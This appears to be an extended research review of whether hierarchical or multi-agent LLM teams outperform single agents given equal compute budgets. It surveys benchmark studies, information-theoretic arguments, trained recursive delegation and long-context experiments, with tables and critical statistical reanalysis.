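- If the claim is about leadership, include a flat team with the same shared notes. If the team uses several models, include the best one alone.
- Say who divided the task. If people did, give the single agent their plan too.
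- Run every set-up several times on every task, and report the results at each level of difficulty with their uncertainty.

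## Do hierarchies still do better when a single agent gets the same budget?

In tests so far, hierarchies mostly haven't done better than single agents given the same budget, although few of these tests include really hard tasks. In the broadest comparison, Kim and colleagues found that teams with a lead agent did far better than single agents on one benchmark, but no better, and sometimes worse, on five others. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same allowance of thinking tokens, and on average the single agents did better at every budget except the smallest. A later study of much longer tasks found large gains only for teams without a leader.

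### One benchmark in six

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each available model in the five arrangements described earlier, giving 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The centralised teams had one lead agent and three subagents.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
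| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts spread over many web pages | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Routine office jobs | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a command line | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

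A simple average over the six benchmarks gives 45.5% for the single agents and 44% for the centralised teams.

Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one subagent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The look-up is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting job was necessary. The team spent its effort on messages about a three-step task. Trained recursive agents, however, did well on deeper recipes.

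In Finance-Agent, a single agent searched for news of a merger, then the company's regulatory filings, and kept moving from one topic to the next without examining any in depth. The centralised team had one subagent for news and regulation, one for filings and one for the effect on operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. Each subagent could do its part with little knowledge of the others' work.

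However, most of the gain on Finance-Agent didn't require a leader. Independent agents, which never communicate, scored 57% higher than the single agent, and agents that debated as equals scored 74.5% higher. The leader added at most the difference between that 74.5% and the 80.8% gain of the team with a lead agent, which is a small gap with only 50 questions per model.

### What did the budgets match?

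*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* is the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of the study. The full paper gives two accounts of how the researchers kept computing budgets equal. In one passage, Kim and colleagues report matching the maximum total number of iterations, so that a single agent gets more rounds of reasoning to make up for having no helpers. In another, they report matching total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial.

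Neither account fits the reported figures. The centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, 285% more than the single agents' 7.2. The two had almost the same average success rate, but the single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. According to the implementation appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 iterations. A centralised team could run five rounds, with three subagents taking three iterations each per round, for a total of 45 plus the lead agent's own.

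If the appendix describes what ran, the teams had the larger budget. The PlanCraft result then counts more heavily against hierarchies, because the teams lost despite the extra computation. The Finance-Agent result becomes harder to interpret, because ten iterations may have been too few for one agent to answer questions that take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. The comparison still needs a baseline of a single agent with 45 iterations, or several single agents with a good way of choosing between their answers. The independent teams don't provide that baseline, because their final step only joined the outputs.

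### Seventeen times the errors?

In a January 2026 post about an earlier version of the study, Kim and colleagues also reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Neither figure can be the increase in wrong answers, because the single agents failed more than half the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as many.

Kim and colleagues based the amplification figures on the tokens in the agents' records, which they used to estimate how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between the arrangements, amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

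The lead agents seem to have caught some mistakes. Agents in centralised teams left out facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. Contradictions were also rarer. These results support the earlier argument for independent checking, but on most of the benchmarks the benefit was too small to make up for the overhead of coordination.

### The 45% threshold

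The study's best-known conclusion is that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45% on a benchmark. The figure comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. Two of its nineteen terms determine the threshold:

0.040 *N* − 0.236 *P N*

Here *N* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents raises the predicted score when 0.040 − 0.236 *P* is positive, which means *P* must be below 0.17. This corresponds to a single-agent score below about 45%.

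The true crossing point could be well below or above 45%, because the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second coefficient is also uncertain, because the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark resemble each other. Correcting for this raises its *p*-value from 0.004 to 0.105, which is no longer significant.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's score survives the correction. But that term's coefficient is positive, which means only that teams also do well on tasks where single agents do well. Another term that survives is more relevant, and suggests that arrangements that amplify errors more also lose more when the single agent is already good.

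The full equation predicts only modestly well, accounting for about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it (cross-validated *R*² = 0.373). An equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of coordination add very little. The earlier version, with four benchmarks, had an *R*² of 0.513. The equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tried it on three newer models, it always predicted the hybrid arrangement, which was never the best.

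The threshold seems to do better as a rule of thumb. It correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. We get the same figure from the published scores, 15 cases out of 16, if we compare each single agent with the best of its four teams. That comparison favours the teams, because each score on these two benchmarks is based on only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. If all five arrangements had a 30% chance of solving each task, the best of the four teams would beat the single agent about 74% of the time.

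Taking the best of four teams gives teams a statistical advantage, so their gains below the threshold are less impressive than they look. All nine single agents that scored under 45% did worse than their best team, but luck could account for six or seven of those cases. Above the threshold, the best team had the same advantage and still lost in six of seven cases, so those losses are more convincing.

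For hierarchies in particular, a low single-agent score is a poor sign that a team will help. Of the six models that scored under 45% alone on Terminal-Bench, two improved with a centralised team, two got worse and two stayed the same. Average single-agent scores on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench are both below the 45% threshold, yet centralised teams gained nothing on the first and did worse on the second. A hierarchy can improve on a low score only if the task divides well.

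### Do better models outgrow teams?

The title of the journal article suggests that smarter models reduce the need for multi-agent systems. In the January post, Kim and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that smarter models increase this need as long as the arrangement suits the task. Both readings go beyond the data, because the threshold concerns a model's score on a particular benchmark. A better model passes the threshold by scoring higher on the same tasks, but harder tasks would lower its score again.

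GPT-5's results illustrate how a model may need no help on one benchmark and benefit from it on another. It solved 65% of the SWE-bench tasks alone and 60% with a centralised team. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 30% alone and 45% with a centralised team. However, each benchmark had only 20 tasks, so these differences are well within the range of chance, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing on either benchmark.

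The three newer models provide slightly better evidence. All three were more capable than any model used to fit the equation, and all three did better on BrowseComp-Plus with a centralised team:

| Model | Single agent | Centralised team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

Every model still scored higher in a team on this benchmark, and the model that scored highest alone gained the least, as expected from the threshold. Only Gemini 3 Flash's gain is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

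None of these averages shows whether the teams solved tasks that the single agent would fail however often it tried.

### Why a single agent should win in theory

Tran and Kiela begin with an argument based on the data-processing inequality, the theorem from information theory that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages a team's members pass on.

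1. The team writes its messages from the context, so *M* = *g*(*C*), where *g* may involve chance. Once *C* is known, *M* tells us nothing more about *Y*.
2. By the theorem, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). The quantity *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The messages contain at most as much information about the answer as the context does.
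3. Equivalently, *H*(*Y* | *M*) ≥ *H*(*Y* | *C*), where *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer.
4. Take any method of answering from the messages. An agent with the full context could write the same messages for itself and then apply the same method, so it would be right equally often.
5. The lowest error rate achievable from the context is therefore no higher than the lowest one achievable from the messages: *P*ₑ(*C*) ≤ *P*ₑ(*M*).

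For example, suppose the answer is one of four cities, all equally likely, and a document contains clues that rule out three of them. A subagent reads the document but reports only the clue that rules out two. An agent that sees only this report has at best a 50% chance of choosing the right city, while one that reads the whole document can always get it right.

The proof is valid, but it compares the best possible uses of *C* and *M*. A real model may fail to use a clue in the middle of a long context but use the same clue in a short report. Tran and Kiela account for this by replacing *C* with *C*′, a degraded version that represents what the model effectively takes in. The theorem does not establish whether *C*′ or *M* contains more information about the answer, so a team can do better than a single agent that uses its context badly enough.

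The argument also has little bearing on problems that are hard to work out. The statement of a mathematical problem already determines its answer, so in the theorem's terms there is no uncertainty from the start. The agent's difficulty is finding the answer with limited computation, which the inequality doesn't measure.

The argument also doesn't cover new information from tools. If a subagent opens a web page that the single agent never reads, its message depends on both *C* and the page, so step 1 fails. Adding the page to *C* repairs the argument, but then it applies to a single agent that has read everything the subagents read. If ten subagents each read 100,000 tokens, that agent needs a million tokens in its context and has to use them well. Engineers recommend delegation most often for this situation.

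### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two collections of questions whose answers require linking several facts. They used two open models, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two commercial ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all without tools. The members of each team shared a total budget equal to the single agent's.

The closest to a hierarchy is the subtask team, in which a planner divides the question into independent parts, workers answer them and another agent combines the results. In the sequential team, each worker takes one step of a plan and passes its output to the next. Debaters answer separately and then criticise each other. These are average scores over the four models and two collections:

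| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Subtask team | Sequential team | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 39.6% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent reaches nearly its best score with 1,000 tokens, and some of the teams then slowly catch up by using more tokens. At the highest limit, Qwen scored 27.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent, using about 1,460 thinking tokens per question. It scored 25.4% as a subtask team with about 3,510 tokens, and 24.4% as a debate with about 4,465.

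The teams' advantage at 100 tokens comes largely from faults in Gemini's budget control. Google describes the budget setting as a guide, and the models can exceed it. On FRAMES with a budget of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37% as a single agent, with 84 reported thinking tokens, and 65% as a sequential team, with 281. The open models stayed within the limit, and counting only their results, the sequential team's lead at 100 tokens shrinks from seven percentage points to two. At budgets of 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent scores higher than all five kinds of team when averaged across the open models.

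At high budgets, nobody can tell how much the Gemini models thought. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked as a single agent with a budget of 10,000 tokens for a MuSiQue question, Google counted 1,687 tokens used, but the model displayed only about 359 tokens of thinking. It displayed almost the same amount with a budget of 1,000. Google's count may include reasoning that the model never displays. Tran and Kiela therefore matched the budgets they requested, the only quantity they could control.

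The main exception to their result is on MuSiQue, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when run as a debate than as an ordinary single agent at every budget, with 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. The debate also involved three times as much reported thinking. The single agent told to weigh different interpretations scored 45.5%, close enough to the debate's score that the difference could be chance. So more thinking explains most of the gap, and debate may explain the rest.

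Sequential teams had no advantage over single agents with either the weaker or the stronger Gemini models. With unlimited thinking, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team, and the gap was equally small for both Gemini 2.5 models.

Teams also answered some questions that single agents got wrong, which the averages don't show. With 1,000 tokens, Qwen's sequential team solved 60 MuSiQue questions that the single agent got wrong, and the single agent solved 96 that the team got wrong. Both failed on 810. The team tended to consider more possible people and places, which sometimes helped it find the right one but sometimes led it away from the question. If the single agent had almost no chance of answering those 60 questions, the team extended what the model can do, but only on 7% of the questions that the single agent failed.

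### Damaged reasoning

To test the exception for badly used contexts, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen's thinking on MuSiQue before it wrote its answer. Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential team scored 22.9%.

| Damage to the thinking text | Single agent | Sequential team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
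| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team did better than the single agent only when most of the text was wrong or masked. That fits the theory, but the test is a poor model of a crowded context window. An agent deep in a long task has too much text, but the text is intact. The researchers instead damaged the model's own reasoning and left the question unchanged. When they added irrelevant sentences, the condition most like a long task, the single agent stayed ahead. Because they damaged only the reasoning, the outputs that the team passed from step to step probably stayed intact, which would protect the team for a reason unrelated to long contexts.

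### When a single agent cannot use the rest of its budget

Some matched-budget studies favour teams. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, the interacting agents that beat majority voting by a few points all ran on Llama 3.1, an older model that does not think at length before answering. The single agent could use extra computation for majority voting, where accuracy levelled off after about ten attempts, or for revising its own answer, which made it less accurate than answering once. Tran and Kiela's single agents could use theirs to think for longer. The two studies may disagree because only Tran and Kiela's gave the single agent a good way to use its budget.

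A team can also cost far more than a single model and still do worse. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that automatically design a team for each task or type of task. A majority vote over five answers from the same model usually did better, although the teams cost up to ten times as much. The clear exceptions were teams using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on very difficult mathematics questions. Teams did not help weaker models on the same questions, which fits the idea that a model needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from a team.

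Jwalapuram and colleagues then made a task that suits a team because it splits into separate work for each of several investors who have bought and sold shares. The agent has to use long price tables to find out which investor could have reached a given profit first, or last. The automatically designed teams still lost to voting, but a team designed by experts beat it with most models. In the experts' version, one agent turned the question into a structured form. Ordinary code then started agents to look up prices and do the calculations for each investor, and compared the results. So dividing the work can help under a reasonable budget, but here people had decided how to divide it, and code did the job of a lead agent.

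The largest gains for teams come from much longer tasks. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips, finding a way to attack a web browser and formalising a mathematical proof. A program could score every attempt. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. The budget was measured by the number of agents, each working for the same time.

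One experiment compared the best result from 100 agents working separately with the best result from ten teams of ten. The teams had no leader, and members posted what they had tried on a shared forum. The best team beat the best separate agent on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

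The result is surprising at first, because ten teams give only ten chances of a lucky result instead of 100. Wang and colleagues explain it with a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* attempts is

μ + σ *a*_N

where *a*_N is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100, so ten times as many attempts add only about one standard deviation. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, separate agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, which gives an expected best of about 82 from 100 attempts. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives about 92 from ten attempts. The formula correctly predicted which side would win on nine of the 12 tasks.

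On the same task, a single agent gained little from a larger budget. Doubling its time from six to 12 hours raised its mean score from 52.0 to 52.7, whereas two agents sharing a forum for six hours, the same number of agent-hours, raised it by 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues varied the time on only this one task, so the result may differ for other kinds of work. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams helped less on tasks that were easy for it but still helped clearly on those that were hard for it, as we would expect from the 45% threshold.

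These gains do not extend to hierarchies. On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a lead agent that assigned the work and collected the reports. The teams with a lead agent did worse than both the leaderless teams and the separate agents at every budget. On one task, finding the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten teams with a lead agent scored 68.4, while the leaderless teams averaged 76.5. The subagents had to wait for the lead agent and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it.

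Part of that loss may come from measuring the budget in agent-hours. A waiting subagent uses up agent-hours but few tokens, so the led teams might do relatively better at equal tokens. The experiment also removed the forum when it added a leader. The led teams might have done better if their subagents could still read each other's notes.

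## Does the advantage of delegation grow as tasks get harder?

The advantage of delegation grows with difficulty on at least one kind of task. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model to delegate, and it barely beat an equally trained single agent on easy crafting recipes but solved 88% of the hard ones, while the single agent solved 20%. Experiments with ledgers, long documents and large programming projects suggest the same pattern, though less clearly. Most of the gain seems to come from keeping each agent's history short, so the gain grows with the amount of work in a task. None of these experiments tests what happens when a single step that can't be divided gets harder.

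### Training a model to delegate

Gandhi and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model that acts by writing short Python programs. Those programs can start copies of the model on subtasks, and the copies can do the same, so each run produces an execution tree. Each agent decides whether to delegate, what to ask for, and whether to run several subagents at once, so the tree has no preset shape.

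The model then learned by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when they lead to a high reward. Every agent in the tree earns its own reward:

*R* = *s* + λ *b*

Here *s* is the agent's success on its own subtask, from 0 to 1, and *b* is the average success of the subagents it started directly. The second term is a delegation bonus scaled by λ. If λ is 0.4, an agent that succeeds while half its subagents fail earns 1.2.

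The bonus depends on the subagents' success rate, so launching more of them doesn't raise it. When Gandhi and colleagues instead rewarded the number of successful subagents, the model launched many of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate eventually plunged. They used the bonus only for Oolong-Real, the test with long game transcripts. They left it out of the crafting test, TextCraft-Synth (λ = 0), because the untrained model already delegated now and then.

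For each task, the training program ran eight trees and compared every agent's reward with the average reward of the lead agents in the other seven. It also gave each level of the tree the same total weight, so that dozens of subagents would not outweigh one lead agent. In a shorter training run, removing this weighting lowered the success rate from 89% to 75%. Delegation also gives the model easier tasks to practise on. A recipe that it cannot yet complete contains smaller ones that it can, so subagents earn rewards before any lead agent succeeds.

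The single agent used the same model and training method but could not start subagents. Both systems trained only on medium recipes, which have four to six levels of ingredients. Easy and hard recipes appeared only in the final test.

### Results by level of difficulty

| Recipes | Single agent, 8K context | Recursive agents, 8K context | Single agent, ample context | Recursive agents, ample context |
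| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (2–3 levels) | 55% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Medium (4–6 levels) | 17% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| Hard (7–9 levels) | 0% | 88% | 20% | 88% |

Agents with 8K context could take in only about 8,000 tokens at once. Agents with ample context could take in 40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in the test, enough for a single agent to fit any of the tasks in its context. The recursive agents did equally well on hard recipes under both limits because no agent in the tree needed a long history.

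With ample context, the recursive agents' lead over the single agent grew from 3 percentage points to 11 on medium recipes and 68 on hard ones. Part of this growth comes from the scale, since no agent can beat a score of 97% by more than 3 points. Odds of success give a fairer comparison, and the advantage grew by that measure too. The recursive agents' odds were about 7 times the single agent's on medium recipes and 29 times on hard ones.

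On Oolong-Real, the advantage grew only in relative terms. As the transcripts lengthened from about 55,000 tokens to 175,000, the recursive agents' score fell from 0.454 to 0.249 and the single agent's from 0.351 to 0.129, while the gap stayed between 0.10 and 0.13. The single agent was also handicapped by its training, when its context window held only 32,000 tokens, too few for any of the transcripts. It learned to search for keywords instead of reading, and mostly kept doing so in the test, even though it then had room for the whole text.

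On the DeepDive web-research questions, the recursive agents solved 40% and the single agent 24%. The difference is eight questions out of 50, which could be due to chance. Gandhi and colleagues report that the trees had an average depth of 4 on questions that only the recursive agents solved and 2.9 on questions that both systems solved. They take this as a sign that delegation helps by putting more computation into harder questions. But the agents chose the depth themselves, so it is not an independent measure of difficulty.

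Finding the one email that answers a question was an easy, short test, and delegation had no lasting benefit on it. The recursive agents learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

### Could repeated attempts close the gap?

On the hard recipes that both systems solved, the recursive agents took nearly three times as many steps as the single agent, so a fairer comparison might give the single agent three attempts. If it had the same 20% chance of solving every hard recipe, its attempts were independent and successes were always recognised, three attempts would solve 49% of the recipes. Matching the recursive agents' 88% would take about ten attempts.

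The single agent's chances of success varied widely between recipes, so even 25 attempts solved only 48% of the hard ones. The recursive agents therefore succeeded on at least 40% of the hard recipes where the single agent failed all 25 attempts, measured as a share of all hard recipes. On Oolong-Real, using a perfect selector to choose the best of the single agent's 25 attempts gave a score of 0.291, still below the recursive agents' 0.320, and took over three times as many steps.

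Instead of making repeated attempts, a single agent could use a larger budget by clearing its history after crafting each ingredient and continuing from a short note. Gandhi and colleagues did not test this on the crafting tasks, where it might well be the strongest single-agent baseline.

### Short histories and unfamiliar lengths

The single agent may have done so much worse on hard recipes because they required longer histories and more steps than it had trained with. It read an average of about 13,000 tokens per step on the medium recipes it solved and about 34,000 on hard ones. Its history grew throughout the task, so by the end it was probably well past the 40,000-token limit used in training. It also needed more than the 200 steps it was allowed in training. The recursive agents read fewer than 2,000 tokens per step even on hard recipes, so what each agent had to process was much like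 what it had seen in training.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, studied this effect by training small neural networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions whose answers are single digits. One network wrote all its working in a single context. The other opened a fresh context for each sub-expression and passed back only the answer. Both learned from the same examples, each with at most 595 tokens of working.

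| Length of working, compared with the training limit | One history | Fresh contexts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| Over 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Fresh contexts made no difference within the familiar range, but just beyond it, the network with one history soon did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut that a network can learn when it has access to everything. In one experiment, they arranged the training examples so that a number deep in the working always matched the final answer. When they removed this coincidence, the network with one history still copied the number 92.7% of the time. The network with fresh contexts, which had no access to the number when it gave its answer, got 87.3% right.

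If the same thing happened in the crafting test, training the single agent on hard recipes might remove much of its deficit, but nobody has tried this. Doing well beyond the training range would still be a valuable advantage, because a problem harder than any yet solved has no solved examples of the same difficulty to train on.

### When does dividing a long task start to pay?

Fresh contexts can also help a model that wasn't trained for the task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-20b on keeping a running balance through ledgers of 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Some entries referred to earlier ones by number, such as an order to release money put on hold several entries before. A single agent worked through each ledger in one context. In the divided version, each agent handled five transactions and wrote a short note for the next agent.

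The single agent failed on 2.7% of transactions while its history was under 2,000 tokens, and on 71% once it passed 36,000. The divided version got the final balance right more often at every length:

| Transactions | Single agent | Divided | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 15 points |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 14 points |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10 points |

Whether the advantage grows here depends on how we measure it. Between 20 and 50 transactions, the ratio of the success rates rises from 1.3 to 4.5, but the gap in percentage points shrinks slightly. This happens on any long task in which every step must be right. In the earlier example of agents that get 95% and 99% of steps right, the gap peaks at 54 points after about 40 steps, then shrinks as both success rates fall towards zero, while the ratio keeps growing. A large ratio on a very hard task may therefore mean only that a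 hierarchy succeeds once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a million.

The same caution applies to a theorem that Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, proved about longer tasks. In their model, a single agent gets each step right with probability σ. A team has *N* agents try each step independently, and if any of them is right, a selector picks the right answer with probability *r*. Over *d* steps, the success rates are

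single agent: σ^*d*  team: [*r* (1 − (1 − σ)^*N*)]^*d*

If the team does better than the single agent on one step, its relative advantage grows without limit as *d* increases. Anchan and Sen object that the team in this model repeats work rather than dividing it. The theorem ignores the team's use of *N* times as many calls, and it assumes that team members never make the same mistake and that long histories don't impair the single agent. It supports sampling each step several times, which doesn't require a hierarchy.

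Anchan and Sen's own model predicts how long a task must be before dividing it pays. They measure losses as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that losses from successive steps add up. Suppose that each step adds *k* tokens to the history, each token of history adds λ to the loss at a step, a handoff note is *s* tokens long, and each handoff costs *h*. If a new agent takes every step, dividing wins when the number of steps exceeds

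2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*)

With 400 tokens per step, 300-token notes, a 2% loss per handoff and λ = 0.000005, dividing a task helps if it has 22 or more steps. If a long history does no harm, λ is zero and dividing never helps.

For the ledger task with five transactions per agent, the measured losses imply that the divided system does better than a single agent above 10 transactions. The divided system's success rates were within 9 percentage points of the model's predictions. However, the shortest ledger had 20 transactions, so the experiment did not test whether a single agent does better below 10.

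Both systems had the same token allowance for each transaction, and on the longest ledgers both wrote about 10,000 tokens, including the notes, so the comparison is fairer than most. But the experimenters decided how to divide the work, and the agents worked one after another with no lead agent. A single agent that wrote notes to itself and cleared its history every five transactions would be practically the same system.

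### Why did crafting teams fail in PlanCraft?

Kim and colleagues found that teams with a lead agent succeeded half as often as single agents in PlanCraft, another crafting game. One reason for the opposite result may be that the tasks were short. Crafting a diorite wall, for example, took three steps, and even trained recursive agents gained little on short recipes. On easy TextCraft-Synth recipes that both systems solved, the recursive agents took nearly twice as many steps as the single agent and were slightly slower.

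The agents in the two studies also divided work differently. The PlanCraft lead agents delegated jobs that needed no separate agent, whereas the recursive agents could choose not to delegate. The recursive agents' trees were generally deeper for deeper recipes.

But the recursive agents did not have to work out a good way to divide the task either, because the recipe supplied one. A function returned the ingredients of any item and the number of levels of crafting it needed. The prompt strongly recommended delegating intermediate ingredients and suggested allowing eight to ten steps per level. The agents also shared an inventory, so an agent could use an item as soon as its subagent finished it, and very little information could be lost in the subagent's report.

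*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) reports consistent gains for teams when agents could pass on what mattered in a short message. When later decisions depended on detailed evidence from earlier ones, teams helped weaker models but hurt stronger ones. One such task was planning a trip whose parts all had to satisfy the same constraints.

Training probably explains the size of the gain in TextCraft-Synth better than it explains the loss in PlanCraft. In Lyu and colleagues' crafting experiment, the ability to delegate added 36 points with training and 3 without, so it did not harm even the untrained model. The cleanest way to separate these explanations would be to run the trained recursive agents on PlanCraft and Kim and colleagues' teams on nine-level recipes.

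### Inputs larger than the context window

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored each long input as a variable in a Python environment instead of putting it in the prompt. GPT-5 received only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words, and wrote code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. Another version stored the input the same way but had no subagents, so comparing the two separates the benefit of delegation from that of keeping the text out of the prompt.

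| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | Stored input | Stored input and subagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Questions about program code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the longest inputs, nearly all the gain came from storing the text. GPT-5 alone scored 0 out of 100 because its context window holds only 272,000 tokens. Adding subagents to the version that stored the text raised its score by about three points. OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent, scored 94 when it received the documents in a file.

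Subagents helped more on the two tasks with shorter inputs, where the answer depends on nearly every entry or nearly every pair of entries. A program can search ten million words for a name by itself, but it needs a model to read questions before it can sort them by meaning. On the pairs task, subagents also cut the average cost from $0.69 to $0.33. However, the samples were small, with 50 counting tasks and 20 pairs tasks. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, subagents added only 4.5 and 5.8 points on these tasks, and they lowered the score on the code questions from 66 to 56.

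Zhang and colleagues also tested long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them, the recursive version 50.6%, and the recursive version with hints about how to divide the problems 65.6%. On the mathematics problems, the recursive version solved only 5.6%, compared with 26% for GPT-5.2 alone, but it solved 32% with hints. GPT-5.2 was evidently much better at working through a good division of these problems than at finding one. The Python environment may explain some of the overall gain, because code can help with problems such as chess even without subagents.

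### More subagents on harder tasks

ReDel's *EMNLP Demo Experiments* claimed in 2024 that delegation improves a model's performance as tasks get harder. ReDel is a toolkit for building recursive agents, and its developers tested GPT-4o with and without delegation on three benchmarks. Delegation raised the score from 0.394 to 0.494 on research questions and from 0.162 to 0.203 on web browsing, and it raised the success rate on travel planning from zero to 2.8%.

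These results do not establish that delegation helps more on harder tasks, because the benchmarks differ in many ways besides difficulty. The relative gain was the same, 25%, on research questions and web browsing. Delegation helped the weaker GPT-3.5 less, even though the same tasks were harder for it. Its scores rose from 0.077 to 0.087 and from 0.085 to 0.092, so a task can apparently be too hard for a model to benefit from delegation.

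*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) sorts tasks within one benchmark, which is more informative. On a business-software test, a planner with a separate agent to carry out its plans did better than a single agent on 24 tasks. Of these, 13 came from groups labelled hard and involved several dependent parts. The advantage shrank with stronger models, for which the same tasks are presumably easier. However, the count of improved tasks leaves out any hard tasks on which the planner did worse.

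In their October 2026 coding study, Li and colleagues counted how many subagents programming agents start when they can choose for themselves. The agents started an average of 6.7 on easy tasks, 7.5 on medium tasks and 15.8 on hard ones. Most of this increase came from LoopsBench, a benchmark of long software projects, which accounted for 15% of the hard tasks but 63% of the subagents started on them. Without LoopsBench, the averages are about 6.3 on easy tasks and 6.9 on hard ones.

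Even if agents steadily started more subagents as tasks got harder, that would not show that delegation helps. An agent may start more subagents because it expects them to help, because a large project has more parts to hand out, or because its first attempts have failed. To measure the benefit, experimenters have to run the same tasks with and without delegation, as Li and colleagues did.

The table shows how much switching on delegation changed the average share of tests passed, in percentage points. The benchmarks are ordered from the smallest programming jobs to the largest.

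| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | −0.6 | −11.9 | −15.3 | −9.3 |
| RepoZero | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 | −8.3 |
| NL2Repo | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 | 0.0 |
| ProgramBench | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| LoopsBench | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 | +4.3 |

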